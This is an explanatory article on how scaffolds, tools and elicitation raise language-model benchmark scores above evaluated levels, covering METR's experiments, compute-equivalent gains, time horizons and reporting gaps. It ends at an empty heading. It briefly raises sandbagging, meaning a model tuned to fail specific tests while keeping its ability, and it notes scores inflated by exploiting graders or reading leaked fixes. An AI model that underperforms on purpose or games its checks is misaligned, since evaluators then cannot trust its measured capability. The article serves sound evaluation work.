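# How tools, scaffolds and teams of AI agents raise capability above a model's evaluated level

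## Models, scaffolds and what a capability score measures

How well an AI system performs a task depends on its model, which is a trained neural network, and on the software built around that model. Developers and safety institutes usually test a new model in one setup, with particular tools, instructions and limits on computation. Other people then run the same model in other setups, where it may do better or worse. Uplift is the rise in performance that comes from adding to the setup without changing the model. These additions range from a small program that lets a model run commands to teams of models that divide a job among them. The size of the uplift matters for governance because company safety policies, and now some laws, impose duties based on what a model can do in tests.

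### What a model does alone

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It works in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one, and its context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and in ordinary use those weights do not change. The model stops when its reply is complete. If the reply contains a command to delete a file, the file is not deleted unless something runs the command. The model keeps no memory of the exchange, so the next call starts only from the text sent with it.

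A scaffold is the software that fills these gaps. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four things it needs: a loop that calls the model repeatedly, tools through which the model's output can affect something outside, a way of managing what goes into the context window, and at least one control (such as a limit or an automatic check) that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops, and without context management, old output soon crowds out the useful information in a long job. A model in a scaffold is an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as the limiting case, an agent with one call and no actions.

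Many engineers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", but "harness" also means the software, separate from the agent, that runs a set of tests and grades the results.

### One run of the loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known loop in *ReAct*, short for "reasoning and acting". They gave a model with frozen weights three commands for consulting Wikipedia. The `search` command returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page does not exist. The `lookup` command returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, and `finish` submits an answer.

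Suppose the task is to name the city where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The scaffold sends the model the question and a few worked examples of the format. The model writes a "thought" saying that it first needs the architect's name, then an action, `search[Sydney Opera House]`, and stops. The scaffold picks the action out of the text, fetches the opening sentences of the page and adds them to the transcript. It then calls the model again with the whole transcript, which now contains the name Jørn Utzon, and the model writes `search[Jørn Utzon]`. If the opening sentences of that page leave out the birthplace, the model can write `lookup[born]`, which may find the sentence that gives it. On the next call the model writes `finish[Copenhagen]`, and the scaffold ends the run.

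The thoughts change nothing in the outside world. If $c_t$ is the context at step $t$ and the model writes a thought $\hat{a}_t$, the new context is $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and the thought has an effect because the model receives it back as input. A run can also end without an answer if it reaches the step limit, which Yao and colleagues set at seven for one set of questions and five for another. Current scaffolds replace the Wikipedia commands with a command line, a file editor or a browser, and many summarise old steps to save space in the context, but the cycle of proposed action, result and next action is the same.

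### What an evaluator fixes

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold as a triple of procedures $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. Here $C_h$ selects the text that the model receives at each step, $U_h$ carries out the model's action and updates the state of the task, and $T_h$ determines when the run ends. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of model and scaffold, and the score, a number between 0 and 1, belongs to the pair rather than to $m$ alone.

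Strictly speaking, tools and instructions are part of the scaffold, but evaluators often vary them separately.

| Setting | What the evaluator decides | How the choice can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which actions are possible: running code, editing files, browsing | Without a way to run code, a programming task becomes a test of writing code blind |
| Instructions | What the model receives before it starts | A bug that cuts off half the task description makes an easy task impossible |
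| Rest of the scaffold | How the loop handles long histories, malformed commands and stopping | A scaffold that drops the oldest text may drop the goal |
| Token budget | How much text the agent may process on one task | An agent on the right track can hit the cap before it finishes |
| Attempts | How many runs each task gets | More runs give a steadier average, or more chances to succeed |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and who or what checks it | A claim to have booked a flight may pass where a check of the airline's database would fail |

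The last two interact, as the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* show. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time and tries it three times, the chance that at least one attempt works is $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, and the chance that all three work is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. An evaluator could correctly report 98%, 75% or 42% for the same agent, provided the report states which quantity it is. The 98% figure suits a case where someone can pick out the good attempt, and the 42% figure suits a customer-service agent that has to get it right every time.

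Readers of published scores often cannot find these settings. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that leaderboards usually credit the score to the model and omit the scaffold that helped produce it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes reporting at least the exact model and its reasoning budget, the scaffold, the test environment, several grades of outcome instead of only pass or fail, repeated trials with their costs, and an archive of what the agent did.

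### The same weights, two scores

An invented example shows how much one of these settings can change a score. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has 20 bugs for a model to fix. A researcher first tests the model on its own, pasting each bug report and the file most likely to contain the bug into a single prompt and applying whatever the model returns. It fixes 3 of the 20, or 15%. The official evaluation uses scaffold A, which lets the model open and edit any file in the project, and the model fixes 8, or 40%.

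Some months later an outside programmer builds scaffold B, which adds one command to run the project's own tests. Under A, the model missed 12 bugs, 5 of them because of small slips such as a wrong variable name. Under B, the test output shows where the slip is, and the model corrects it. But the model fails to fix one bug that it fixed under A, because the long test logs use up the token budget before the repair is done. It fixes 12 of the 20 bugs in total, or 60%, compared with 40% under A. The model's weights have not changed, and both scores are accurate.

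### Why a score is a lower bound

Write $B(M, H)$ for the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$, as Zhang and colleagues do. If $H_0$ is the scaffold that the evaluator happened to use, then

$$B(M, H_0) \le \max_H B(M, H),$$

because the best scaffold is at least as good as any particular one. The evaluator knows the left-hand side. Nobody knows the right. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, put the asymmetry in terms of evidence: a success proves that the capability exists, while a failure may mean only that the evaluator did not find the prompt, tool or extra training that would have brought it out. They see no principled way to tell when an evaluator has drawn out everything a model can do. For the misuse of a model by people, they allow that evaluators could in principle settle for less, since it would be enough to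 do better than every plausible attacker. That advantage mostly disappears once the weights are public.

The inequality assumes that the successes are genuine, but they may not be if the model saw the solutions in training or exploited the scoring program. It also covers only the test tasks, so it does not show how well a score carries over to messier work. The maximum means little unless someone limits which scaffolds count, because a programmer could write the answers into the scaffold and get full marks from any model. A useful bound refers to scaffolds that a competent team might plausibly build for tasks it has not seen.

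A model's evaluated level usually already includes help from a scaffold, because evaluators rarely test the bare model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most of their models in a basic scaffold with Python, a command line and simple handling of long histories. They used a slightly different one for two OpenAI models that had trouble using tools. The effort spent tuning scaffolds also varies between models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that Kwa and West's team spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did lighter work on the rest.

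This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. METR, the non-profit evaluation organisation that produced Kwa and colleagues' work, published early guidelines for it in March 2024. METR asks evaluators to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, for three reasons. First, people may modify the model, for instance if its developer releases the weights, a thief takes them, or employees inside the company adapt them. Second, even if the weights are safe, many users will try many prompts and tools on a widely deployed model, and no evaluator can put a firm limit on what they will find. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

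In METR's procedure, the evaluator runs the model on a development set of tasks, sorts the failures, and then runs the real test. Some failures are "spurious", such as a refusal or an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left. The evaluator should repair these or even count the run as a success. Others are "real", such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to fix these on the development set but does not correct for them in the test. Some failures fall between the two because fixing them for one kind of task hurts performance on another. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "informed and reasoned guesses only".

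### Two questions about uplift

At the end of the procedure, METR wants evaluators to declare that another team is unlikely to improve much on their result. This compares their result with what another team could achieve, whereas most people who hear that scaffolds make models more capable think of comparing a model with a scaffold to the same model without one.

In the invented example, scaffold A raises the bare model's score by 25 points and scaffold B by 45. Such gains help to explain why agents can do work that chatbots cannot, and some researchers convert them into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. But they are little help in judging whether the official evaluation misled anyone, because that evaluation already included a scaffold.

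An evaluation understates a model's capability if a better scaffold beats the one it used. In this example, the model scored 40% with the evaluation's scaffold and 60% with a better one. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation, here 20 points. The bare model scored 15%, so a headline that "scaffolding quadruples performance" would be true of the example but would badly overstate the gap. If a task requires tools and every sensible scaffold that provides them does equally well, the uplift over the bare model can be large even though the evaluation was sound.

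The conclusions of a study of the gap therefore depend on its baseline. If a new scaffold beats an untuned ReAct loop, evaluations that use untuned ReAct loops probably understate capability, but the result may not apply to evaluations whose scaffolds engineers spent weeks tuning. If the new scaffold also uses ten times as many tokens, its advantage may come from the extra tokens, which is one argument for plotting performance against the token budget instead of quoting one score. For multi-agent systems, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that researchers test a strong single agent with the same total budget before they claim a benefit.

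The second question is also the one that matters to a regulator, or to a company deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a developer's evaluation measures the capability that the developer's own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) brought out, and a third party with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed it. A rule that requires one evaluation before release depends on the difference being small, or on someone having allowed for it.

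### The main tests

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from three benchmarks. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. *SWE-bench* (2023) has 2,294 tasks, each of which is to resolve a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects by changing the code. The widely used SWE-bench Verified keeps only the tasks that are clearly specified and that tests can check. The version of Terminal-Bench described in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) has 89 command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or training a model, each with its own test suite and a reference solution.

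The time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced, is a way of turning such results into a unit that people can grasp. Skilled professionals first do the tasks against the clock. The researchers then fit a curve for the probability that an agent succeeds at a task which takes a person time $t$:

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\,\beta\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p = 0.8$ and taking natural logarithms gives an 80% horizon of $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which for $\beta = 1$ is a quarter of the 50% figure. Both come from the same two fitted numbers, and for that reason one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), cautions against treating them as fully independent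 measurements.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person who is new to the project two hours. The agent itself usually finishes them faster. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude.

Like any other capability score, a time horizon measures a model together with its scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff choose the scaffold using a small development set, sometimes a ReAct loop, sometimes a commercial product such as Claude Code, and then run each test task six times under token and time limits. Since May 2026 the page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

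## Expressing the gain as extra training compute

A five-point rise on one benchmark may reflect far more ability than a five-point rise on another, so comparing the gain from a web browser with the gain from a good prompt requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Earlier research had found that performance rises fairly regularly with training compute, so an improvement can be expressed as the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Their survey was the first systematic one of this kind, and its numbers describe models from 2020 to 2023.

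They surveyed post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tools: teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine or a browser.
- Prompting: changing the input text, for instance by adding solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning ("chain of thought").
- Scaffolding: programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. This is narrower than "scaffold" as used so far.
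- Solution choice: producing many answers and picking one.
- Data: fine-tuning on more or better examples.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the survey covers more than uplift.

The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement comes from four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$ without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained with the same compute $C$, this time with the enhancement.
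3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that would bring an unenhanced model up to $p^*$.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

If a model with a calculator does as well as an unaided model trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5. Both models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no training run using less compute would have reached the same performance.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a large model just to find $C'$. Davidson and colleagues instead searched published papers for cases where a small enhanced model $M_E$ beat a larger plain model $M_L$, preferably from the same family. In each case, the ratio $C(M_L)/C(M_E)$ is a lower bound on the gain.

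### One case in full: a verifier and a hundred answers

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI worked on maths word problems with GPT-3 models of two sizes, about 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (weights). They had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, then fine-tuned a model called a verifier to predict which solutions were correct. Given a new problem, the original model wrote 100 candidate answers, the verifier rated each one, and the system submitted the highest-rated one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models to answer directly.

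The small model with a verifier beat the large model without one. OpenAI had trained both on 300 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. (This fits the 6.7 billion parameters they give for the small model elsewhere. With 6 billion, the ratio would be 29.) The gain is "greater than 26" because the small model did better than the large one, and there was no larger GPT-3 to compare it with.

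The verifier's training data came to 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the original 300 billion. Answering a question took about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system generates 100 answers and then reads each one again to rate it. The small model uses only about one twenty-sixth as much compute per token as the large one, so the system uses nearly eight times as much compute per question as the large model needs for a single answer. This is a small obstacle to showing that a capability exists or solving a few hundred problems, but a large one to serving millions of users.

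### The estimates

The main figures from the survey follow. Running cost is a multiple of what the model cost to run before the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: calculator, search engine, calendar and others (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; about 1 (no gain) on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
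| Tools: web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting: a few solved examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting: chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks; less on others | 0 | 10 |
| Scaffolding: an agent that searches a tree of possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on short programming tasks | 0 | about 80 |
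| Solution choice: verifier | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Solution choice: verifier trained on each step of a solution | About 8 beyond an ordinary verifier | 0.001% | 1 |
| Data: carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | Over 67 on two hard sets of problems; about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | 1 |
| Data: human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

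Most of the gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and the one-time costs are usually below 1% of the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people who could never afford to train a frontier model could still improve one, and they proposed that developers leave a safety margin for such improvements.

The compute figures leave out labour. Training a verifier on each step took very little compute, but it also required 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each. Only the three rows with zero one-time compute describe methods that leave the weights unchanged, so only those rows measure uplift. All three methods increase the compute needed to run the model.

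### What a large figure can mean

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the papers they drew on were likely to report large gains. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it works. An estimate also requires a comparison with a bigger model that doesn't use the technique, and researchers are more likely to include one when their small model beats it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems and put little weight on any single estimate, but they think the estimates are informative in aggregate. Aggregating reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that raises nearly every estimate, so the typical gain is probably lower than the table suggests.

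A high figure can also mean that more training does little for that particular test. This is clearest where the authors had no suitable pair of models and fitted a line instead. Suppose a score rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and an enhancement adds $\Delta$ points. Then

$$\text{gain} = 10^{\Delta/s}.$$

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5, and the paper assumes that GPT-4 took ten times the training compute. The LATS agent scored 39 points above a plain ReAct loop, so its gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had been 20 points, the same 39-point improvement would have counted as a gain of about 90, and with a gap of 10 points, nearly 8,000.

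Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, had the most extreme result. On a benchmark of competition problems, fitted lines showed that combining fine-tuning with majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1,200,000. On a benchmark of school word problems, the same combination was equivalent to multiplying it by 6. The larger figure is about 10^6 because the techniques raised the score about six times as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues call some of these figures implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line assumption.

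Their estimate for chain of thought depended heavily on which models they used. The original figure came from Google's PaLM family, whose largest model had been trained on too little data for its size. This understated the benefit of scaling and so overstated the gain from chain of thought. When they repeated the calculation with results from another set of models, at 52 and 175 billion parameters, the gain on seven of eight benchmarks fell to between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the formula gave 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought was very harmful. In fact, it raised the larger model's score on that benchmark by more than ten points. The formula gave the wrong result because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way.

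This measure cannot be calculated for many agent scaffolds. A language model that cannot run code or open a web page will fail to set up a server however much training it has had, so there is no $C'$ to estimate. The gain for LATS could be estimated only because short programming exercises are among the few agent benchmarks that a bare model can also attempt. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, which would also come closer to measuring the elicitation gap.

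### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR (formerly ARC Evals) published a more direct test in March 2024. It added one improvement at a time to the same model and measured success rates, without converting the gains into compute. The test set had 195 tasks in 12 groups, including repairing broken servers, simple programming puzzles, estimation problems and a selection from GAIA. METR gave each run a budget of 500,000 tokens, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens.

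The first stage kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model's training. With a simple scaffold that could run Bash and Python commands, GPT-4 completed 5% (±2) of the tasks before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% (±6). This improvement was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then held the June 2023 model fixed and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, added file editing, browsing and vision, and adjusted the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Success rose 8 points to 38% (plus or minus 6), a gain METR reports as not statistically significant. The experiment had too few tasks to distinguish a modest real improvement from none.

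Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. The ReAct version performed very poorly until METR added its own code for shortening long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long.

The result suggested that the developer had made large gains before anyone outside had access to the model. Outsiders who then worked on the scaffold could add much less. On that reading, an evaluator will miss most of what a model can do by testing the raw version, but not by testing a competently fine-tuned one.

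This fits the earlier survey better than it may seem to, because many of the largest figures there come from fine-tuning, often compared with models that had received little or none. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is the same kind of enhancement as InstructGPT, which had a gain of 3,900. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this sort of fine-tuning uses well under 1% of training compute, so a thief with the raw weights would lack expertise and human data more than computing power.

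METR listed reasons why the experiment might mislead in either direction. It had chosen some tasks because a GPT-4 Turbo agent had some success with them, which could exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which made OpenAI's contribution look larger. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and someone with the weights might do much better. The tasks also did not test dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have optimised less for those abilities, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them. METR's staff still expected "substantial headroom".

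### Forecasts of future gains

The survey and the experiment both describe techniques that people had already found. A developer who releases a model's weights, or has them stolen, needs to know what the same model will be able to do with the techniques of the next few years. Lifland, Becker and Campos made a rough attempt to forecast this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also in March 2024.

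They first marked down each published gain to what it might be worth on an average task, a notion they admit is poorly defined. They credited the web browser with a gain of 20 on question answering, for example, but counted only 8 because it helps less elsewhere. Then they had to combine the gains. Two techniques that each give a gain of 10 rarely give 100 together, since they often fix the same mistakes. The authors handled this with discounts that they chose by judgement. For the five kinds of enhancement, sorted so that $C_0$ is the largest gain and $C_4$ the smallest, the total is

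$$C_0 \cdot C_1^{M} \cdot C_2^{M^2} \cdot C_3^{M^3} \cdot C_4^{M^4},$$

where $M$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher $M$ means that the gains stack better. They settled on $M = 0.6$, and the total then grew about tenfold a year.

The paper's running totals depend heavily on that choice. The latest figures for the five kinds are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which multiply to more than 800 million without any discount. With $M = 0.6$ the total is about 45,000, with $M = 0.3$ about 1,200, and with $M = 0.8$ about 2.4 million. The yearly growth rate varies less, from about fourfold to fortyfold. The paper also notes that no enhancement is likely to bring GPT-2, a 2019 model, up to GPT-4's level at competitive programming, which caps the gain there below 10,000. That is well under the 45,000 its method gives for an average task.

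Lifland and colleagues warned readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and recommended that future work track raw performance instead of compute equivalents for most purposes. A year later, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Lifland (2025) listed the tenfold rate among other evidence but advised taking it "very lightly". Lifland's best guess for all software progress, including better training methods, was about 6.3-fold a year. If that guess is right, gains from enhancements alone can hardly grow faster than this for long.

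Experiments would settle more than further adjustments to the formula. The obvious one is to keep a single model for several years and apply each new technique to it. Almost nobody does this because, as Aaron Scher explains, developers replace a base model after a little under a year and a flagship fine-tuned version after a few months, so they have little reason to keep improving an old one. The tasks that people care about change nearly as fast. Direct evidence is therefore scarce for the situation that worries policymakers, in which someone keeps working on an old model.

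### Enhancements that became part of the model

Several of the techniques in the survey have since moved from the prompt or the scaffold into training. Fine-tuning to follow instructions was already standard practice in 2023. Chain of thought followed in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Such a model already thinks step by step without being prompted to. Teamwork between agents may also move into training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts, and the research group expects developers to train models to work together instead. Training can teach a model to use a browser or a compiler, but the tool itself still has to be supplied separately.

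Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It fits an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute (the compute used in initial training) to benchmark scores for one family of models, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match its reasoning counterpart. On a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1. Across three benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

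That figure combines two effects. A reasoning model has had extra training, and it also writes much more before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the comparison, has an extended thinking mode that uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch AI compared the model with and without this mode and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be a little over threefold from each.

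The estimates share some weaknesses with those of 2023. They rely on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from, and they come from benchmarks with easily checked answers, where reasoning helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. But these estimates are better than most of the survey's, because they use an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line and compare models from the same developer. A controlled experiment would be better still. Epoch AI ran one for training methods in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, using a small copy of GPT-2 and measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. The experiment didn't test scaffolds or prompts, but it shows that researchers can measure a gain themselves instead of taking it from other people's papers.

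Training compute has become a worse measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The usual measure of pretraining does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stage with a smaller model.

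A compute scale would therefore place GPT-5 behind GPT-4.5. A scale built from test results places it well ahead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

in which $C_m$ now stands for the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ for the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, about a year's progress at the frontier. No assumption about compute enters the calculation. But many of the scores come from outside sources that did not use the same scaffold for every model, so part of what the scale credits to a model may belong to its scaffold.

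### How far published tests lag behind

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of this measure that Epoch AI keeps up to date, can be used to check how current the published evidence is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models on applied work in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. It compares the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. On the index, where GPT-5 scores 150, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers' lag grew by about 4 points a year.

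The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers do not give their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The median was much smaller, at 3.52, in the 746 papers with a known test date and an index score, but researchers who report a date may also choose their models more carefully.

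The full text was available for 4,766 of the papers, so the audit could check whether they reported tool access and other settings. Among papers that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether it had any. Among those that tested a reasoning model, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, just over 1%, reported every setting that applied to their model. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A reader who learns from such an abstract that AI fails at some clinical task usually cannot find out whether the model had access to a search engine.

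Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such omissions might add up on SWE-bench Verified. They start from a published score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, including an older model, no tools and a poorer scaffold, which lower it to 9.9%. This result shows little about scaffolds, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons, and each of those also changes the model. The other six are estimates from the nearest public results. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they act independently, an assumption Lifland and colleagues had tried to avoid.

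The audit also did not repeat any of the tests with a newer model or a better setup, so it cannot establish how many conclusions would change. The expectation was that papers with negative findings would have used models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones, but the audit found no such difference.

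## How tools and the agent loop raise results

Researchers usually measure the gain from an agent scaffold by keeping the model fixed, changing the software around it and comparing the share of tasks solved, as METR did with GPT-4. They use this method because nobody can work out a compute-equivalent gain for most scaffolds. Most of these comparisons change several parts of the scaffold at once, so researchers cannot tell from the total gain which part produced it.

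In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a scaffold into four parts: the instructions that set the agent's role and goals, the procedure it follows (including when to check its work and when to stop), its tools, and its memory. Experiments with one family of models suggest that the format in which the model and its tools exchange messages also matters, though *ReCreate* leaves it out because the researchers think it makes little practical difference.

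### Running code

A language model does arithmetic by writing one token after another, and a single wrong digit spoils a long calculation. If the model can run code, it only has to write a correct program, and the computer does the calculation exactly. For example, counting the numbers below 10,000 that are divisible by the sum of their own digits would take thousands of error-prone steps in text, but a loop of a few lines returns the count. The program does not help if the model has misread the problem.

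*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports results for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. The model scores 72.1% without tools and 90.4% with them on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

A model can fail to use a tool if it has learned to call it by another name. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the benchmark's public leaderboard listed it at 26%. Mavrin read the leaderboard's logs and found 860 calls to a tool named `apply_patch`, which the leaderboard's scaffold did not contain. To find other tool names the models had learned, Mavrin sent gpt-oss requests with no tools defined, recorded the names it called anyway, and then supplied tools with those names. The position of the tool definitions in the prompt also mattered. The model did not call the tools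 reliably when the definitions were where OpenAI's documentation recommends. When Mavrin moved them to the system message, which comes first, the model listed the project's files in 99% of the trials that called for it, compared with 29% when no tools were defined.

Mavrin also wrote a scaffold that used the model's own message format instead of converting it to a more common one. With both changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at its high reasoning setting and 53.3% at medium. OpenAI had published 60.7% and 53.2%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the format, and it covers only the smaller model. Mavrin's explanation of the larger model's 36-point gap is therefore an inference, though the 860 failed calls make it plausible.

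### Finding and changing files

Most practical work depends on information that is not in the model's weights, such as the current contents of a company's code, and tools for searching and reading files supply it. The model also needs a reliable way to edit files. With only a command line, it has to use shell commands, where a misplaced quotation mark can ruin the edit. A dedicated editing tool replaces specified text with new text. In the newsletter *AI Realist*, msukhareva describes a developer who tried to reproduce a Qwen model's published 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. An agent with only a command line scored about 28%, and adding a text-replacement tool raised the score to 50.7%. This is one developer's account, but the size of the increase fits Mavrin's finding that a missing editing tool can hide a large part of a model's ability.

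A tool can also return less than it appears to. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes an agent that the software company Funnel uses to answer questions about its own data. One of the agent's tools showed only the first 20 rows of a result. The model, GLM-5.2, needed more rows and kept sending the same database query, 254 times in one run. Every call succeeded, so the scaffold never registered an error. Claude Opus 4.8 worked around most of these problems in the same scaffold. GLM-5.2 answered each call more than twice as fast as Opus but made 66% more tool calls, and its tasks took 14% longer.

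Too much access instead makes scores too high. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that some of their test environments contained versions of the code saved after the bug had been reported, so an agent could read the official fix in the project's history. When they removed those later versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 affected tasks fell from 84.7% to 76.7%, while GPT 5.5's fell by about a point or less.

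### Seeing mistakes

If the scaffold runs a program the model has written and returns the output, the model gets the file name and line number of any crash. Tests give it similar feedback on errors that do not cause a crash.

The feedback has to measure the right thing. Hao and colleagues found that agents doing data analysis often judged their statistical models by accuracy on the same data used to fit them, which makes almost any model look good. The underlying language model could hold some data back for checking, but did so reliably only when the scaffold told it to. An agent's assessment of its own work is also no substitute for a test. An Anthropic engineering article on scaffolds for long-running tasks reports that agents tend to rate their own output too highly, particularly on matters of taste such as design. A separate judging agent starts out lenient too, but Anthropic found it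 much easier to make that agent sceptical than to make the first one critical of its own work.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three sets of tasks. Much of the variation in the runs it examined closely came from how the scaffold returned failures to the model, resumed interrupted work, and determined that a task was finished. The study ran each task once and did not give every combination the same budget or tools, so these findings are observations about a few matched runs, not measured effects.

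### Working within a limited memory

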